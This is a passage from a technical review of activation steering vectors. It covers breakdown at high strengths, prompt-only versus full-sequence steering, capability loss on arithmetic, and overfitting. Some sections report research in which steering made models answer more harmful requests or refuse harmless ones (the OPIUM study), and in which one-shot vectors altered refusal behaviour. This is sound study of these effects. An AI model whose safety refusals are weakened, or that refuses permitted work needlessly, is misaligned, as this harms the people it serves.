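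Some models also fall into repetition more easily than others. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most likely next token given only the last two. In eight of the models, a large share of the starts led to the same token, which then repeated forever. Training data alone doesn't explain which models do this. Pythia and the larger GPT-Neo models were trained on the same text collection, and in both families the starts most often led to a newline. The Pythia models then kept repeating it, while the GPT-Neo models almost always went on to produce other tokens.

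Two models could therefore respond differently to the same steering, one repeating itself and the other drifting from topic to topic. This is weak evidence about steered answers, though, because they always follow a prompt, and as few as nine tokens of preceding text can change the result.

### Two objectives at factor 40

Wu and colleagues compared how vectors from two training objectives break down when the steering factor is too high. The instruction asked for herbs to dry, the concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences, and the factor was 40. Neither vector's output named any herbs. With the vector trained on the language-modelling objective, the model wrote mostly disconnected words and commas, such as "delightful is, joyous joyful", and used the word "is" more than ten times. With the RePS vector, it wrote recognizable phrases, such as "a joyous gathering that brings delight",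 but strung them together into sentences that made no clear point.

Wu and colleagues say this contrast holds across all concepts, and suggest that RePS learns a direction for whole sequences while the language-modelling objective learns one for individual words. They support this with the finding that vectors trained on the language-modelling objective are better at detecting a concept in text the model reads. But the two vectors for a given concept point in similar directions. Multiplying each by the model's output matrix, which gives its direct effect on each token, produced similar rankings of tokens at the top and bottom. If the two vectors directly raise and lower the same words, the difference in the outputs must have another cause. The vectors may differ in length, the small difference in direction may matter at high strengths, or the later layers may respond differently.

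A factor of 40 is also probably outside the range used in training. Wu and colleagues don't name the model behind the example, but 40 is near the top of their test range for Gemma-2 and near the bottom for Gemma-3, so a breakdown this severe suggests Gemma-2. If so, 40 is twice the highest factor used in training. Suppose a concept word starts 6 logits behind a rival word and gains 0.3 per unit. At factor 20 the two are equally likely, so the model can still predict the other words in a training response. At factor 40 the concept word leads by 6 logits and has a probability of 99.8%. Neither loss penalizes this, because neither is computed at factor 40.

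Wu and colleagues report that the language-model judge's fluency scores follow similar trends for both objectives as the factor rises, so the scores don't reflect the contrast. A scale of 0, 1 and 2 may be too coarse to separate broken sentences from loose words, and both outputs are equally useless as answers to the question about drying herbs. Counting how many of the word pairs in each output are distinct would better test the claim about phrases. AxBench reports each method at its best-scoring factor, so text like this should rarely enter the published scores.

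### Vectors made without training

If untrained vectors break down in the same way, the breakdown doesn't require a training objective, although one might still make it worse. Two 2026 studies tested difference-in-means vectors on longer writing tasks.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of messenger chats, news articles and scientific papers. To control topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability, they computed a vector for each property from 100 pairs of contrasting texts. They tested thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, at strengths from −5 to 5. Beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, summary quality fell substantially in every model, though less in larger ones.

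The model first invented facts that suited the steering direction, then at higher strengths repeated words associated with it. Braun and colleagues had people check 25 news summaries per setting for statements that contradicted the article. With a small Llama model, they found 4 without steering, 9 when steering towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, and 10 towards negative sentiment at the same strength. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, they found 1, 4 and 3. Steering for readability added fewer errors, probably because a summary can use simpler words without changing its facts. These samples are small, but they suggest that steering can add factual errors that AxBench could miss, because none of its three scores measures factual accuracy.

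One example from Braun and colleagues is directly relevant to the comparison at factor 40. It used the toxicity vector and an article about British energy bills, which had risen by 55% in a decade. When they subtracted the vector at strength 1.5, the small Llama model generated praise for "positive trends" in energy, then repeated phrases about the positive and supportive aspects of people's lives. Subtracting it at strength 5 produced little except the word "and", while adding it at strength 5 made the model repeat a single swear word.

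So one untrained vector can produce both kinds of breakdown, looping phrases at a lower strength and single words at a higher one. The difference between the RePS and language-modelling results might therefore mean only that the RePS vector has a weaker effect at factor 40. Comparing the two at several strengths, with vectors of equal length, would show whether the training objective matters here.

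Toxicity was the hardest property to add. The 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote toxic summaries only at strengths of 2 and above, where the quality was already collapsing. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. A plausible reason, based on the logit account, is that safety training lowers the starting logits of toxic words, so a vector strong enough to raise them also overrides grammar and content.

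Steering needed less strength when combined with a prompt. On Gemma-3-12B, a prompt asking for the desired sentiment plus a strength of 0.5 moved the average sentiment to about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. This also fits the logit account, because a prompt can raise the concept's words where they make sense, while the vector raises them everywhere. In the example with "joy", if a prompt cut the starting gap from 6 logits to 2, the word would reach 50% at factor 4 instead of 12. Braun and colleagues found that the combination gave the best trade-off between control and quality at moderate strengths. At high strengths the text still degenerated, and the prompt could make it worse.

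In another test, the vector was switched off for any token whose activation already lay further towards the target than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the text but weakened the control. Steering only when needed seems to help, but some of the effect on the target property came from steering tokens that were already past that average.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) computed 36 vectors for writing styles such as rhyme, emojis and formal tone. For each vector, they looked for the layer and strength that produced the strongest style while keeping the average coherence score at 75 out of 100 or higher, a threshold meant to exclude repetition. Even after this tuning, some vectors produced incoherent text and others barely changed the style. Incoherent text was more common with Qwen2.5-7B, and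 weak effects were more common with Llama-3.1-8B.

Subbiah and colleagues then applied two vectors at once, and the results suggest that the length of the total push matters a great deal. To compare their methods, suppose both vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and tuning gave each a factor of 3. Adding the vectors after multiplying them by their factors gives a push of length 3 · √2, or about 4.2, and averaging them gives half that. In another method, they scaled each vector to length 1, averaged the two, and multiplied the result by twice the typical vector length, which gives about 1.4 here. The table shows the push lengths from this example and the scores from Subbiah and colleagues, on scales from 0 to 100.

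| Method | Push length in the example | Coherence, Qwen | Coherence, Llama | Style, Qwen | Style, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum, after removing any overlap | 4.2 | 36.8 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 56.5 |
| Each vector at its own layer | 3 at each of two layers | 40.5 | 47.7 | 49.9 | 53.0 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 2.1 | 47.9 | 65.0 | 45.4 | 52.3 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 1.4 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 36.5 | 46.2 |
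| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 1.4 | 75.9 | 87.6 | 56.4 | 49.2 |

The shortest added vectors produced by far the most coherent text. They didn't always weaken the style, since on Qwen the average of unit vectors at layer 20 had the highest style score of any method. The actual scaling factors varied between vectors, so the lengths are only a rough guide.

Subbiah and colleagues also combined up to four vectors on two practical tasks, writing summaries and emails. The average of four unit vectors at right angles has length 0.5, compared with 0.71 for two, so the push gets weaker as vectors are added. Coherence rose for this method, as the length explanation predicts. The average of the tuned vectors should get shorter too, but its coherence fell. That may be because the tuned method uses separate layers whenever tuning picked different layers for the vectors, or because something besides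 length also affects coherence. With four vectors, most methods produced text with no trace of the requested styles.

Even single vectors often worked less well on these tasks, especially summaries, than on the short questions used to tune them. Before steering, a style's words may be less probable in a news summary than in advice about coffee, so a strength tuned on the advice can be too weak for the summary. Raising the strength would bring back the risk of repetition.

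## Damage from steering every token

A steered answer can be fluent and still wrong. The largest measured losses in accuracy come from full-sequence steering, the usual practice of adding the vector at every token. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao and colleagues compared it with prompt-only steering, which adds the vector only at a few prompt tokens.

### What the vector does to attention

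At every layer, a model's attention heads compute a query, a key and a value vector from each token's activation. The dot product of the current token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score. The head turns these scores into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to take a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' values. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

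Full-sequence steering changes both the current token's activation and the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. When the model processes the 100th token of its answer to a 20-token prompt, it uses the keys and values of 119 earlier tokens, all of them steered.

The effect is easiest to see in the first layer above the steered one. Let Q and K be the matrices that turn an activation into a query and a key, and ignore the rescaling of activations and the encoding of word order. When the model processes token t, the score of an earlier token i is

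Q(h_t + a·v) · K(h_i + a·v) = Qh_t·Kh_i + a·(Qh_t·Kv) + a·(Qv·Kh_i) + a²·(Qv·Kv)

Only differences between the earlier tokens' scores affect the attention weights, so the terms a·(Qh_t·Kv) and a²·(Qv·Kv), which are the same for every earlier token, cancel. The term a·(Qv·Kh_i) remains, and it doesn't depend on t. It raises the scores of the same earlier tokens whichever token the model is processing, so a strong vector makes tokens throughout the text attend to the same few places.

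Suppose the earlier tokens have attention scores of 0 for the marker that opens the text, 2 for "herbs" and 1 for "dry". Their weights are then 9%, 67% and 24%. If steering adds 4 to the marker's score and leaves the others unchanged, the weights become 84%, 11% and 4%, and the current token receives little information about herbs.

With prompt-only steering, the vector isn't added to the answer's tokens. In the first layer above the steered one, their attention scores for unsteered tokens are still Qh_t·Kh_i, while their scores for steered prompt tokens gain an extra term, a·(Qh_t·Kv). The steered tokens may therefore take a larger share of the attention, but "herbs" still scores higher than "dry". The extra term depends on the current token, so its size can vary over the answer. In higher layers the effects mix, because every activation there already contains information read from the steered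 tokens. If the last prompt token is steered, the vector also directly affects the first word of the answer, since the model computes that word from the last prompt token's activation.

Bao and colleagues examined real attention weights in layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B, with the vectors added at layer 10. They used one concept (references to dates and publication information) and one question (how to make a cake), followed each time by the same opening words of an answer. With the full-sequence vector, all tokens attended heavily to the marker that opens the text, and in three of the layer's eight heads the model almost stopped attending to the words of the question. With the prompt-only vector, the weights looked much like those of the unsteered model. This fits the formula, but it is a single example, and a change in attention doesn't necessarily harm the answer.

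### Arithmetic and multiple choice

Bao and colleagues measured the harm more directly by testing the capability of steered models on tinyGSM8K, a shortened set of arithmetic word problems, and tinyMMLU, a shortened version of the MMLU test of general knowledge. Each prompt included five worked examples. The models had to answer while a vector pushed them towards an unrelated subject such as programming, and the results are averages over 50 AxBench concepts. Training set both the strength and the direction of each vector, and the preference objective was the part of RePS that adds the concept.

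| Accuracy (%) | tinyGSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | tinyGSM8K, Gemma-2-9B | tinyGSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B | tinyMMLU, Gemma-2-2B | tinyMMLU, Gemma-2-9B | tinyMMLU, Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 54.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Steering prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 | 53.7 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
| Full-sequence, language modelling | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 41.1 |
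| Full-sequence, preference | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| Prompt-only, language modelling | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 | 52.9 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
| Prompt-only, preference | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 | 59.2 |

The models lost nearly all of their ability to do arithmetic when steering vectors were applied at every token. On Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell from 97% to about 7%, although the text was still readable. A language-model judge scored answers steered with the language-modelling vectors 1.19 out of 2 for fluency, compared with 1.27 for answers written under a steering prompt. For staying on the problem, the vector-steered answers scored 1.19 and the prompted answers 1.95.

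On arithmetic, where the vector was applied affected accuracy far more than the training objective did. Steering only a few prompt tokens instead of every token raised accuracy by 40 to 72 points. Changing the objective changed accuracy by at most 5 points for full-sequence vectors and less than 2 for prompt-only vectors. However, the full-sequence scores were so close to zero that the objectives had little room to differ.

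The difference between the two training objectives is clearer when the full-sequence vectors are weaker. At half strength on Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on tinyGSM8K was 75.2% with the language-modelling vectors and 59.1% with the preference vectors. The preference vectors also did more damage on the other two models at half strength. However, they steered more strongly too. At full strength on the same arithmetic problems, their concept score on Gemma-2-9B was 1.35, compared with 0.96 for the language-modelling vectors. The greater damage therefore doesn't show that the preference objective produces worse directions.

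tinyMMLU gives a less uniform picture. On Gemma-2-9B with the language-modelling objective, steering every token left 54.2% and steering a few left 55.4%, so position hardly mattered. With the preference objective, the gap was 15 points. The full-sequence vectors did less damage on tinyMMLU than on arithmetic everywhere, probably because a multiple-choice question needs one correct decision and a word problem needs several in a row. If steering left each step with a 60% chance of being right, the model would get 60% of single decisions right but only 8% of five-step solutions.

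The scoring rule accounts for some of the lost accuracy in arithmetic, because an answer to a tinyGSM8K problem counted as correct only if it contained the right number. In one case, a prompt-only vector steered Qwen2.5-32B towards code on a problem about the cost of a food delivery. The model wrote a Python program that would have printed the right total, and the answer was marked wrong. Only about a quarter of AxBench concepts concern code, so the rule can't explain a drop in accuracy from 97% to 7%. It could explain a fair part of the drop from 97% to 78% under prompt-only steering, although accuracy was still 93.4% with steering prompts for the same concepts, scored under the same rule.

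The damage also varied widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. On Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation across prompt-only vectors was 17 to 20 points on tinyGSM8K.

### Which tokens to steer

Prompt-only vectors that avoid damaging the model are of little use if they don't steer it. Bao and colleagues tested steering at different token positions on ten concepts per model, with prompts that averaged 13 to 21 tokens. The table shows the best overall score and the best concept score found for each choice of position in a search over training settings. The two scores in a pair may come from different settings.

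| Steered tokens | Gemma-2-2B: overall / concept | Gemma-2-9B: overall / concept | Qwen2.5-32B: overall / concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and answer | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First 4 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last 4 | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First 1 and last 1 | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 1.12 | 1.10 / 1.24 |
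| First 2 and last 2 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |
| First 4 and last 4 | 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 1.09 | 1.13 / 1.30 |

Steering every token of the prompt, but none of the answer, produced the strongest concepts on all three models, so steering doesn't have to continue while the model writes for the concept to appear. But this choice had the worst overall scores in the table, so leaving the answer unsteered isn't enough to avoid damage. The damage probably occurs because the vector also alters how the model represents the instruction, which leaves it with a poorer record of what the user asked.

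Steering the first two and last two tokens gave the best overall score on every model. In Gemma's chat format, none of these tokens belongs to the user's request. The first two mark the start of the text and of the user's turn, and the last two are the word "model" and a line break, which introduce the answer. Bao and colleagues suggest that steering the first tokens does little harm because they carry only formatting, and that steering the last tokens has a strong effect because the answer follows them immediately. These hypotheses fit the scores, since steering only the first four tokens produced the weakest concepts in the table.

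Bao and colleagues used the four-token version for the larger AxBench test, with 500 concepts on each Gemma model and 100 on Qwen2.5-32B. Prompt-only vectors scored higher than full-sequence vectors on all three models with both training objectives. With the preference objective, the scores were 0.803 against 0.769 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.905 against 0.886 on Gemma-2-9B, and 1.102 against 0.982 on Qwen2.5-32B. With the language-modelling objective, they were 0.758 against 0.736, 0.859 against 0.821, and 1.049 against 0.919, in the same model order.

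On Qwen2.5-32B, the gain from prompt-only steering was 0.12 to 0.13, enough to put the preference vectors slightly above a steering prompt (1.060). On the Gemma models, the gains were only 0.02 to 0.04. Scores varied between concepts with a standard deviation of about 0.37, and each vector was trained only once, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The arithmetic results are much stronger evidence for prompt-only steering than these AxBench results, which are weak evidence on their own.

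A full-sequence vector can't simply be reused on four tokens. For the same concept, full-sequence and prompt-only vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.25, while vectors trained for the same positions with different objectives had similarities above 0.5. The trained direction therefore depends more on where the vector is applied than on the loss. Prompt-only vectors were also longer, at 10 to 40, while most full-sequence vectors were shorter than 10. The steering factors differed too, so these lengths don't measure how strongly each vector steers, but they do suggest that a prompt-only vector isn't just a weaker full-sequence vector.

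Other methods that act only on the prompt have done worse. Belitsky and colleagues (2025) proposed editing the stored keys and values at all layers, using vectors that are computed from contrasting prompts rather than trained. Bao and colleagues tested this on ten concepts with Qwen2.5-32B and got an overall score of 0.180, although they didn't tune the strength of the edits.

LoReFT is a trained method that makes more flexible edits than adding a fixed vector. Wu and colleagues applied it to the first five and last five prompt tokens at four layers. With the language-modelling objective, it beat a full-sequence vector on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, by 0.768 to 0.663. It scored lower than the vector on Gemma-3-12B, by 0.714 to 1.219, and on Gemma-3-27B, by only 0.129 to 1.228. Wu and colleagues think a wider search over settings might have helped. The Gemma-3 answers also ran to 768 tokens, compared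 with 128 for Gemma-2. An edit to the prompt might lose its effect over a long answer, and the AxBench test of prompt-only vectors would not reveal this because it was also limited to 128 tokens.

Steering fewer tokens saves too little computation to matter in practice. Bao and colleagues also count this saving as an advantage, since adding a vector at 4 tokens takes 37 times less computation than adding it at all 148 tokens of a typical prompt and answer. But they estimate that even full-sequence steering adds only about 0.00003% to the computation of a seven-billion-weight model.

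### Long prompts and requests to avoid the concept

The tinyGSM8K prompts were about 1,000 tokens long because they included worked examples, so four tokens made up only 0.4% of the prompt, compared with about a fifth of a 20-token prompt. On these long prompts, the prompt-only vectors had little effect on the smaller models. On Gemma-2-2B they scored 0.33 to 0.36 for the concept, against 1.18 to 1.42 for full-sequence vectors. On Gemma-2-9B they scored 0.51 to 0.61, against 0.96 to 1.35. Some of the arithmetic accuracy these models kept was due to weak steering.

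The fairest comparison is on Qwen2.5-32B with the language-modelling objective, because prompt-only and full-sequence vectors both had concept scores of about 1.02 on the arithmetic problems. Accuracy was 78.2% with prompt-only vectors and 6.6% with full-sequence vectors. At least on this model, steering every token reduced accuracy more than expressing the concept required. A steering prompt did better than either kind of vector, with a concept score of 1.55 and an accuracy of 93.4%.

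To test how easily users can override the vectors, Bao and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini rewrite the AxBench instructions to include a request to avoid the concept. One rewritten instruction is a request for places to visit in the United States in November, without any reference to nighttime. The researchers also ran the full-sequence vectors at 80% and 50% of their trained strength. The table shows the results for the language-modelling objective.

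| Method | tinyGSM8K accuracy, Gemma-2-9B | tinyGSM8K accuracy, Qwen2.5-32B | Overall score when told to avoid the concept, Gemma-2-9B | Overall score when told to avoid the concept, Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-sequence, full strength | 8.6% | 6.6% | 0.791 | 0.914 |
| Full-sequence, 80% strength | 32.4% | 32.7% | 0.328 | 0.665 |
| Full-sequence, 50% strength | 75.2% | 82.0% | 0.124 | 0.149 |
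| Prompt-only | 68.4% | 78.2% | 0.582 | 0.707 |
| Steering prompt | 88.6% | 93.4% | 0.080 | 0.125 |

Halving the strength of the full-sequence vectors restored most of the arithmetic accuracy, and on both models they then did less damage than prompt-only vectors. The damage from steering every token therefore depends on the strength. But the rewritten instructions overrode the weakened vectors almost as easily as they overrode a steering prompt, and a steering prompt reduces accuracy less, so the weakened vectors are a poor choice for resisting such instructions.

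Prompt-only vectors are less resistant than full-sequence vectors at full strength, but they preserve far more of the model's arithmetic ability. At 80% strength, full-sequence vectors were worse than prompt-only vectors in every column of the table. On tinyMMLU, however, Gemma-2-9B scored 67.2% with full-sequence vectors, compared with 55.4% with prompt-only vectors and 62.1% with a steering prompt.

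The prompt-only vectors' weakness may come partly from the length of the rewritten instructions, which averaged 53 to 61 tokens, compared with about 15 for the originals. Testing the vectors on harmless instructions of the same length would separate the effect of length from the effect of being told to avoid the concept.

### Steering only some of the time

Before the work on prompt-only vectors, Wu and colleagues suspected that steering every prompt token and generation step could make answers less fluent or less relevant to the instruction. They tried two kinds of learned gate that set the steering strength separately for each token. One computed the strength from the token's activation, and the other chose it from a short list. Neither gave a significant improvement, and both slowed training and generation.

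Other attempts used fixed schedules that stopped the steering after a set number of tokens, limited it to certain steps, or varied its strength linearly or along a cosine curve. Another used a probe, a small classifier that estimates how strongly the concept is present, and steered only when the estimate was below a threshold. Adding random noise to the direction in both training and generation helped slightly, but the overall gains from these methods were negligible.

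These results seem to conflict with the success of prompt-only steering, but there are two possible explanations. A vector trained to act at every token may be the wrong vector for acting at a few, as the low cosine similarities suggest. It's also possible that the benefit didn't show up in steering performance, the measure Wu and colleagues used to judge their variants. Even prompt-only steering barely improved steering performance on the Gemma models. A schedule could have doubled a steered model's accuracy on arithmetic without improving its AxBench score. Testing this by running the early-stopping schedule on tinyGSM8K would take little compute.

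### Changing the vector to remove side effects

Another approach leaves the positions alone and corrects the direction. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, started from the finding that a vector for one trait can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. They optimized a new vector v to behave like the original vector v_A on one set of prompts, A, and like no steering at all on another set, B:

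loss = ‖z(v, A) − z(v_A, A)‖² + λ · ‖z(v, B) − z(0, B)‖²

Here z is the last prompt token's activation at a chosen layer above the steered one when the model is steered with the vector in brackets, and λ sets the weight of the second goal. After every step, the method rescales v to the length of v_A, so it can't reduce side effects just by shrinking the vector. Aravindan and colleagues call the method training-free because the model's weights stay frozen, but it optimizes the vector by gradient descent. To reduce side effects on safety, it needed only 32 harmless and 32 harmful prompts.

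The second term adds prompts on which the model should behave normally, which the usual training objectives lack. But Aravindan and colleagues tested the method only on untrained difference-in-means vectors, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured side effects as harmful answers and needless refusals, and did not measure lost accuracy in arithmetic.

One of the vectors made the models more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction or shutdown. With this vector, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45.0% of harmful requests, up from 28.7% without steering. The optimized vector brought that share back to around the unsteered level or below and kept the intended effect, which Aravindan and colleagues measured with multiple-choice questions.

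They also tried to repair a vector that makes models refuse harmful requests, because it made them refuse harmless ones too. The optimized vector v has to match the original vector on harmful prompts and the unsteered model on harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector cut harmful answers from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full answers to harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. The optimized vector raised full answers to harmless requests to 61.3%, above the unsteered level, but harmful answers went back up to 27.5%, which undid about three quarters of the original vector's reduction.

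On Llama-3.1-8B, the original vector cut harmful answers from 25.3% to 15.3%, while the optimized one cut them only to 20.3%. The share of harmless requests answered in full fell from 43.7% without steering to 39.0% with the original vector and 41.0% with the optimized one. Optimizing the vector therefore lost half of the reduction in harmful answers and recovered a little less than half of the lost full answers. Running the original vector at half strength might have had much the same effect, but Aravindan and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

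The method also needs prompts that separate the wanted effect from the unwanted one. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of a vector that makes a model write in another language. Matching the unsteered model on harmful prompts would preserve the refusals but also turn them back into English. Similarly, if the second set of prompts were arithmetic word problems, a new casino vector should preserve the model's sums but would also learn to leave casinos out of the answers.

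## Overfitting to small training sets

AxBench provides 72 responses containing the concept to train a vector of roughly 2,000 numbers for Gemma-2-2B. The responses average about 100 tokens, according to Bao and colleagues, so the vector is trained on some 7,300 tokens, or three to four for each of its numbers. With so little data, the vector could easily overfit to peculiarities of those responses.

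A steering vector can't memorize the training responses one by one, because whatever is specific to a single token tends to cancel out in training. But patterns that recur by chance add up, just as the concept does. If twenty of the instructions happened to be about food, a gambling vector could lower its loss by favoring food words. When there is only one training response, the vector can memorize it, as the sentence vectors of Subramani and colleagues showed.

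Training also repeats the same responses many times. Wu and colleagues searched over 6, 12 and 18 passes, and judged each setting by scores on generated text. If long training had caused serious overfitting, 6 passes should usually have scored best. They selected 6 for only one of the eight steering vectors trained with the language-modelling objective or RePS, and 18 for four. Bao and colleagues allowed up to 24 passes on the Gemma-2 models and settled on 12 in six of eight cases. Moderate repetition doesn't seem to hurt, though more than that doesn't seem to help much.

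### What the responses teach besides the concept

Two training responses for the concept of biochemical compounds show how much a vector could learn besides the concept. One is the explanation of fixed assets from Wu and colleagues, and the other is an answer about Christmas colors from Bao and colleagues. Both are single dense paragraphs in which gpt-4o-mini wrote that the subject "can be likened to" something biochemical and later used "akin to". The casino answer about noble houses also contains "akin to". A vector that makes "akin to" more likely would lower the loss on all three responses, whatever the concept.

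A preference objective could cancel such habits if the same writer produced both responses in each pair. Wu and colleagues took the plain responses from the model to be steered, so the two responses differ in writer as well as concept. Bao and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini write both, yet on both Gemma-2 models the two groups' full-sequence preference vectors scored within about 0.01 of each other. This is only weak evidence that the writer's style is harmless, because Bao and colleagues also trained the strength together with the direction, and RePS may give the plain response so little weight that its writer hardly matters.

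A more direct fix would be to have the steered model write its own training responses, for instance by prompting it to include the concept. The vector would then have no foreign style to learn. Wu and colleagues say they haven't tried this but suggest it might make training converge more smoothly.

Each training response also ends with an end-of-text token, so a vector can lower its loss by making the model stop after about 100 tokens. This could help explain the high scores of vectors trained without the token, since Bao and colleagues also found that the judge tends to favor longer answers. On Gemma-2, the 128-token cap on answers probably limits the effect. On Gemma-3, however, Wu and colleagues chose a cap of 768 tokens because prompted models scored best on average with that cap. A vector that had learned to stop after 100 tokens would be at a disadvantage there for reasons unrelated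 to the concept.

### What a test of overfitting needs

To test for overfitting, we have to measure performance on both the training data and other data. Suppose we train a vector on 60 of the 72 responses and hold out the other 12. During training, we can track the loss on both sets and the scores of text the model generates for new instructions.

| Loss on the 60 training responses | Loss on the 12 held-out responses | Scores of generated text | Likely explanation |
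| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | Falls | Rise | The vector is learning the concept |
| Falls | Rises | Fall | The vector is fitting chance patterns in the 60 responses |
| Falls | Falls | Fall | The vector is learning the writer's habits, or the text breaks down once the model continues from its own output |

The problem in the last row is easy to miss because gpt-4o-mini also wrote the 12 held-out responses. They probably contain "akin to" about as often as the other 60, so a vector that has learned the phrase does well on them. Held-out responses from a different writer would help catch this.

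In their main comparisons, Wu and colleagues and Bao and colleagues report only scores of text generated for new instructions. These scores are a good guide to how useful a vector is, but without scores on the training instructions as well, blaming a low AxBench score on overfitting is a guess. For example, the language-modelling vector scored 0.663 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. A score of 1.2 on its training instructions would suggest overfitting, whereas 0.67 would mean the vector was mediocre on both sets.

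### Concepts from code and mathematics

Wu and colleagues found that scores on AxBench differ significantly between concepts about ordinary text, code and mathematics. This difference is the clearest sign of poor generalization on the benchmark. About two thirds of the concepts concern text, a quarter concern code, and the rest mathematics.

Bao and colleagues list the ten concepts for which their prompt-only language-modelling vectors did worst on Gemma-2-2B, all with overall scores between 0 and 0.1. Eight are about code and two about mathematics, including "end-of-comment markers in code" and "mathematical problem-solving phrases". If the kind of concept made no difference, the chance of a bottom ten with no text concepts would be about 1 in 50,000.

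Wu and colleagues suspect that the training instructions cause the overfitting. AxBench chooses these instructions to match the type of concept, so those for a mathematics concept come from datasets such as GSM8K, while all the test instructions come from AlpacaEval. The vector is therefore trained to add mathematics to answers that are already about mathematics, but is tested on adding it to answers about other subjects, such as travel advice.

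This could leave the vector with very little to learn. A model answers an arithmetic problem with numbers and equations even without steering, so those tokens are already likely and contribute little to the loss. Results from Gemma-3-12B also suggest this. Wu and colleagues trained a vector for each of 20 formatting rules, then used it in reverse to keep the format out of answers. This worked for emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular language, but less well for the past tense, the passive voice and double line breaks between paragraphs. They explain that emojis and foreign languages are further from the model's usual output, so the vector has more to learn from the examples.

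A simpler explanation is that code concepts are hard to work into an everyday answer. For example, an end-of-comment marker has no obvious use in a list of places to visit. Steering prompts could help tell the explanations apart, because they need no training instructions. If prompted models also did badly on code and mathematics, the concepts themselves would more likely be the problem.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by making new training data for the Gemma-3 models, drawing the instructions for every concept from the pool for ordinary text. They plotted the new scores for each kind of concept, but did not state how much of the difference disappeared. The overall scores are consistent with a modest improvement. On Gemma-2-9B with the old data, the language-modelling vector at layer 20 scored 73% as high as a steering prompt. With the new data, it reached 82% on Gemma-3-12B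 and 79% on Gemma-3-27B. But the Gemma-3 experiments also used different models, longer answers and more tuning, so the new data may not be the cause.

If the training instructions caused the problem, it was probably because they were too similar, rather than too few. A training set of 7,200 programming questions instead of 72 would still contain no requests for travel advice. The vector needs to be trained on different kinds of instructions, since adding more programming questions probably wouldn't fix the problem.

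### Training on fewer examples

Bao and colleagues tested the effect of training set size for ten concepts on Gemma-2-2B. They trained vectors with the language-modelling objective on 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 72 examples, repeating each run with three random seeds. The concept, instruction and fluency scores all generally rose with the number of examples.

A prompt-only vector trained on three examples scored 0.438 overall on ten concepts. With all 72 examples, the best setting in an earlier search scored 0.70 on the same ten concepts. The difference in means, which uses 144 examples, scored 0.297 at the same layer on the full set of 500 concepts. A trained vector can therefore perform surprisingly well with very little data, though the comparison with the difference in means is rough because the concepts differ.

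With fewer examples, these vectors produced less of the concept and also had lower instruction and fluency scores. A vector that had merely learned too little should steer weakly, and weakly steered answers are usually fluent and on topic. One would expect lower scores if the vectors had instead picked up the peculiarities of a few responses.

The experiment also changed the amount of training. Bao and colleagues kept their usual settings of 12 passes in batches of 12, so a vector gets 72 updates with 72 examples but only 12 with 3 examples. Their prompt-only vectors start as random numbers with a large steering factor. Some of that randomness may remain after 12 updates, and it could damage the text without any overfitting. Retuning the settings for three examples didn't help, giving a score of 0.433. But if the retuning stayed within their usual limit of 24 passes, no vector got more than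 24 updates. Training on three examples for 72 updates would show whether the problem is too little data or too little training.

### Vectors trained on one example

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, deliberately trained steering vectors on a single example. They wanted a method for models that misbehave only on rare and unknown prompts, where nobody can collect a large set of contrasting responses. They optimized a vector on one prompt to make a chosen response more likely, to make it less likely, or to do both with two different responses, and then applied the vector to other prompts.

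On safety-related behaviors such as refusal, the best vectors changed what the model did on most of the new prompts. This is good evidence that a tiny training set doesn't have to produce an overfitted vector, even though such a vector has enough capacity to memorize its training text. But vectors trained in the same way on different examples did much less, so the result doesn't show that small sets are safe in general.

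The training loss is unlikely to reveal which vectors will generalize, because a vector can fit a single short text in many ways. Dunefsky and Cohan had some success reading the steered output on a handful of validation prompts and adjusting the settings. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes those prompts part of the data, so the method is no longer strictly one-shot.

One of their experiments shows how narrowly a vector can learn its target. When Gemma-2-2B has to continue from a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, it often writes "Just kidding!" and gives the correct facts. Single-example vectors removed phrases like "Just kidding!" from all the outputs, but the model still went on to give the correct facts, now without announcing the correction.

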